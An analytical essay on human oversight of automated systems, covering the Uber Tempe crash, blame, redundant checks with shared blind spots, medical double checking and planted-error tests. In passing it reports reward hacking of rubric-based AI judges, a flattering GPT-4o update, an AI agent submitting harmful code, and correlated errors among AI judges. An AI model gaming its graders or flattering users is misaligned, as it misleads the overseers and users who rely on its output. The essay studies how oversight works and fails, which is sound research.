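In a 2019 journal article, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over goes wrong. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it by absorbing the blame.

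Her term describes much of what happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car that had been driving itself for 19 minutes killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. She was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, because touching either would switch off the automatic driving.

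The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Vasquez is looking down |
| 5.6 seconds | The car first detects Herzberg. It then classifies her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object by turns |
| 1.5 seconds | The car predicts a possible collision and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | It finds that it cannot avoid her by steering, but holds back from braking for one second in case of a false alarm |
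| 0.2 seconds | It begins to slow down and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez takes the wheel |

At about 40 miles an hour, the car travelled roughly 100 metres in the 5.6 seconds after it detected Herzberg, but less than four metres after the alert, so nobody could have prevented the crash by responding to the alert. However, investigators concluded that Vasquez would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact if she had been paying attention. They found that a television programme had been streaming on her phone.

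Uber had made the crash more likely in several ways. Its engineers had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. The company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automatic driving. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. The Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

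In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that she bore both criminal and civil liability and that Uber escaped all legal liability. This is overstated, because Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, although a settlement does not establish fault.

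Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had designed a job in which her attention was likely to fade, and then removed the colleague who might have noticed. Her punishment may make other test drivers more careful, but it gives a company little reason to redesign the job.

The same pattern appears in a 2017 accident that Crootof and colleagues describe, in which the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering the ship, and the touchscreen text showing this was too small for either helmsman to notice. The Navy charged the captain with negligent homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

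### Does more human influence make responsibility harder to assign?

Vasquez's role in Tempe was what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, since she could stop the automatic driving but not otherwise influence it. They would prefer the law to push companies towards involved interaction, in which the machine repeatedly prompts the person for input. For example, a credit system might prompt a loan officer to say whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, or what could replace a missing credit history.

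They also claim that this has an unavoidable drawback, which they describe as a trade-off between explainability and responsibility. If a person only approves or rejects a finished output, everyone can see what she did. But when she and the machine exchange questions and answers, they argue, her answers change what the machine does next and its questions change how she sees the case. After many such exchanges, it may be impossible to say whose contribution caused a bad result.

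In this argument, when the person has more influence, it is harder both to explain her part in the result and to hold anyone responsible for it. "Trade-off" is a confusing name for this because explainability and responsibility decline together, and the actual trade-off is between her influence and other people's ability to trace it.

Even in that form, the claim is too strong, because Chiodo and colleagues treat predicting what a system will do as equivalent to explaining what it has done. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, sequences of answers, so nobody could study every possible outcome in advance, but only one sequence happens in any one case. If the bank keeps a log, an investigator can change the seventh answer, run the program again and see whether it still refuses the loan. This works best if the program always responds to the same answers in the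 same way, as it does in Chiodo and colleagues' mathematical model. The investigator still could not be sure how the loan officer would have answered the later questions.

Tempe also shows that blame may not be assigned fairly even when it is easy to assign. Vasquez had obviously failed to brake, so it was easy to focus on her. Many people had made Uber's decisions about staffing and software over many months, and no single decision was as visible as a driver looking at her phone.

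Courts can also assign responsibility without knowing exactly what caused the harm, as Chiodo and colleagues themselves point out. They describe British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords held that each employer at fault should pay damages in proportion to its share of the exposure. Within months, Parliament changed the law so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them, leaving the employers to divide the cost among themselves.

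A law on AI could follow the second approach. A customer harmed by a credit system could claim full compensation from the bank, which would then recover a share from the provider if the software was at fault. The customer would not have to work out whether the loan officer or the software had made the decisive mistake, and the bank would have a financial reason to give its loan officers enough time, information and authority to prevent such mistakes.

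## Do several human checks add up?

Trainers, explainers, governors and users can each miss a fault, but because they work at different times and with different information, one may catch what the others miss. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. They often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this idea. Their paper is about technical methods for making AI safe, but the same reasoning applies to human checks.

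### Four checks that each catch 80% of faults

Suppose a trainer, an explainer, a governor and a user each catch 80% of faults. If they fail independently, meaning each is equally likely to miss a fault whether or not the others missed it, then 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%, of faults get past all four.

Now suppose that all four are blind to the same 10% of faults, perhaps because none of them has the bank's current fee schedule. Each still catches 80% of all faults, so each must miss only one in nine of the faults that they are able to see. The share that gets past everyone is

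0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)<sup>4</sup> = 10.01%

which is about 63 times as many.

| Number of checks | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if everyone shares a 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |

The bank could not tell these situations apart by testing each person separately, because everyone scores 80% in both. When people share a blind spot, checks after the second catch almost no additional faults, so adding a fifth person who shares it would make no noticeable difference. Adding someone who caught only half of all faults, but whose misses were unrelated to the others', would cut the share of faults that everyone misses from 10% to 5%. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for research, where a less reliable safety method can deserve priority if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

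### How checkers come to share a blind spot

Two checks can miss the same problem if they use the same standard. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, with an AI judge grading the answers against rubrics. Strong AI judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original, while judges without the rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including particular content.

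The judges without a rubric were also AI models and may have had their own biases. Still, a developer who trained and tested with the same rubric would have seen only the improvement. Human graders who followed that rubric faithfully could have the same problem.

Checkers can also depend on the same documents. Anthropic's board, its trust and any outside reviewers all read a Risk Report drafted by the company's staff. If the draft leaves out a worrying test, all of them can read it carefully without knowing the test exists. Helen Toner discovered the missing GPT-4 safety approvals by asking for the original documents.

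A shared employer can weaken several checks at once. A tight launch date, like the one OpenAI's leaders reportedly set for the original GPT-4o, leaves less time for every internal check.

Good evidence is harder to find on what happens when every reviewer uses the same AI tool. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a forecasting study, comes closest. It compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But a reviewer who consults two companies' models is probably getting a less independent second opinion than she thinks.

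Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected if people were moving towards the truth. This is weak evidence, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, which was too soon for many people to have become dependent on a chatbot.

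AI graders from different companies can share errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

### Double checking in hospitals and laboratories

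Medicine offers some of the best evidence on whether a second person helps. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two readers examined without seeing each other's decisions. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. The second also recalled 612 more women for tests, about 530 of whom turned out not to have cancer. Those extra recalls may be justified when a missed cancer can be fatal, but they would not be if false alarms did as much harm as misses.

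A second reader is less independent if she can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women in England and found that a second reader who knew the first had recalled a woman was more likely to recall her too. In this trial a third reader settled disagreements, so a second reader who followed the first prevented a third reading. Hiding the first decision lowered the odds of recall by about 8%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Earlier research cited in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that readers who could not see the first decision recalled more women and found more cancers. The effect on recalls may therefore depend on what a clinic does when its readers disagree.

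Double checks of medication have a weaker record. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) observed nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them, but only 36 (1%) received an independent check. For 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, and double checking took about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

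The study included too few independent checks to show whether independent checking works. Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, but those nurses may be more careful anyway.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the process behind the required second signature as "performative at best". One nurse said of a repeated dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", reasoning that fails if Wednesday's dose was wrong. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that each checker may leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

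*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments that help explain these results. People searched 320 images resembling mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. In the first experiment, the members of a pair could not see each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Two people who each found 40% and missed targets independently would together find about 64%, so knowing that somebody else was also checking did no apparent harm. Pairs did raise more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

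In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from her partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images, then showed none of the targets in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, though the difference between 7.0 and 7.6 could be due to chance. In the last quarter, pairs still found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%.

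Results have been worse when two people monitor a system at the same time. Cymek describes simulations of a chemical plant in which people checked the automation less when they had a partner. In one, the two people together checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person alone. Two aviation studies found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. People are more likely to reduce their effort when nobody can tell who contributed what, and *Lean back or lean in?* suggests this can also happen in teams of people and robots.

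A second check therefore seems most useful when the checker starts from the original evidence, does not know the first checker's verdict and is personally accountable for her own.

### What the checkers tell one another

Keeping checkers apart has a drawback, because people learn from their colleagues. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between those users and its developers, and between users and the people affected by their decisions. On this view, professionals develop expertise by dealing with others, so training one person and assigning her to monitor a system is not enough to make her a good overseer.

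Banks worries that an AI system's apparent certainty will discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice, and that flattering systems will make them less tolerant of criticism. For example, a clerk who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague about a deadline may not hear that the rule changed last month. The prediction is plausible, but the effect has not been measured.

People can follow both Banks's advice and the evidence for blinding by recording their own judgements first and discussing them afterwards. Mammography clinics do something similar when two readers work separately and a third settles their disagreements.

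In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with eight AI experts and the diaries of two engineers who had built a customer-support chatbot. The chatbot's first version answered from the product manuals, but its replies often differed from how support staff solved problems in practice. The engineers rebuilt it around procedures written by people and gave support staff a web page where they could update topics and record questions the chatbot could not resolve. This let the staff add knowledge that was missing from the manuals.

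It was less clear who had the authority to decide. People negotiated this according to their expertise, the task and how much they trusted the chatbot's output, and often went beyond their formal roles. They also had to negotiate when automatic scores conflicted with human judgement. Human evaluation took so much time that the team used it selectively.

Informal authority can let the best-informed person decide, but it also lets everyone assume someone else has checked. Suksakul and colleagues found that written records helped by preserving decisions and the reasons for them. Their study is small, draws on engineers' accounts of their own project, and did not measure whether clearer authority would have prevented errors.

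Even information that reaches the right people may not change their decision. OpenAI's managers knew of testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update and launched it anyway.

### Planting errors

Airports regularly test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. When the screener spots it, the software tells her it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that these tests expose screeners to threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

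*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for letters that rarely appeared. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target and the researchers planted only one kind, students became no better at finding the other. If the bank planted only wrong deadlines, its clerks might notice more wrong deadlines and still overlook a reply that revealed another customer's balance.

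Planted errors can also show whether staff perform a check at all. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff caught or avoided a median of 6 of 8 planted errors and hazards, but carried out a median of only 1 of 7 steps in the double check, a shortfall that counting signatures would not have revealed.

An organisation can look for shared blind spots by planting errors in the work its reviewers check. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 planted errors and each misses 20. If they fail independently, about 4 errors should get past both. If 12 get past both, the reviewers probably share a blind spot, and a third reviewer with the same training and information may not help much. The organisation has to record which errors each reviewer missed, because each reviewer's total is 20 in both cases.

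An organization can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, so it should also collect examples from complaints and incident reports. Developers have a similar problem when they use a second AI judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded a model's answers every 20 training steps, both with the judge used in training and with a stronger one from another model family. A growing gap between the scores was a sign that the model was learning to exploit the training judge. Comparing the scores would not reveal mistakes that both judges make.

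There is much less evidence that planted errors make people better at reviewing AI systems. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands measured how many its testers noticed, but did not test whether repeated practice would help them notice more.

### Other ways to strengthen the whole

Override rates are easy to track but hard to interpret. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who overrides 5% of its outputs may be correcting every error, or she may be choosing at random and correcting only one error in 20. A sudden change, such as a fall in overrides just after managers introduce a bonus for speed, is more informative. Planted errors can then show whether the reviewers have become less careful or the system has improved.

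Rotating staff might stop people from relying too much on a particular colleague. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, the second person spent less time checking and missed more errors when the first person was highly reliable. But rotation also breaks up teams whose members know each other's weaknesses, and none of these experiments tested rotation.

The case for separate reporting lines also rests more on reasoning than on measured results. A reviewer can object more easily if the person whose work she checks does not decide her pay or promotion. The open-source maintainer who rejected an AI agent's harmful code had this independence, but one success does not show how much it usually helps.

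Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting all the checks together. For each layer of oversight, an organisation records its purpose, the tools available, and the overseers' skills, authority, duties and intentions. It also notes who the overseers report to, which signals they monitor, and how they assess risks, make decisions and intervene.

They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, an AI system scores recorded interviews, and poor sound quality can lower an applicant's score by causing errors in the transcript. Filling in the template revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. It also showed that the compliance officers depend on others to report the problems they assess, so they may never hear about one that both the hiring manager and the technician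 miss.

These trials showed that people could use the template, but did not test whether it reduces errors. It should be most useful for finding gaps in what people know. If the bank listed what information each person who checks its chatbot has, it might find that none of them has the current fee schedule. Giving the schedule to the clerk would then help more than hiring another reviewer who lacks it.
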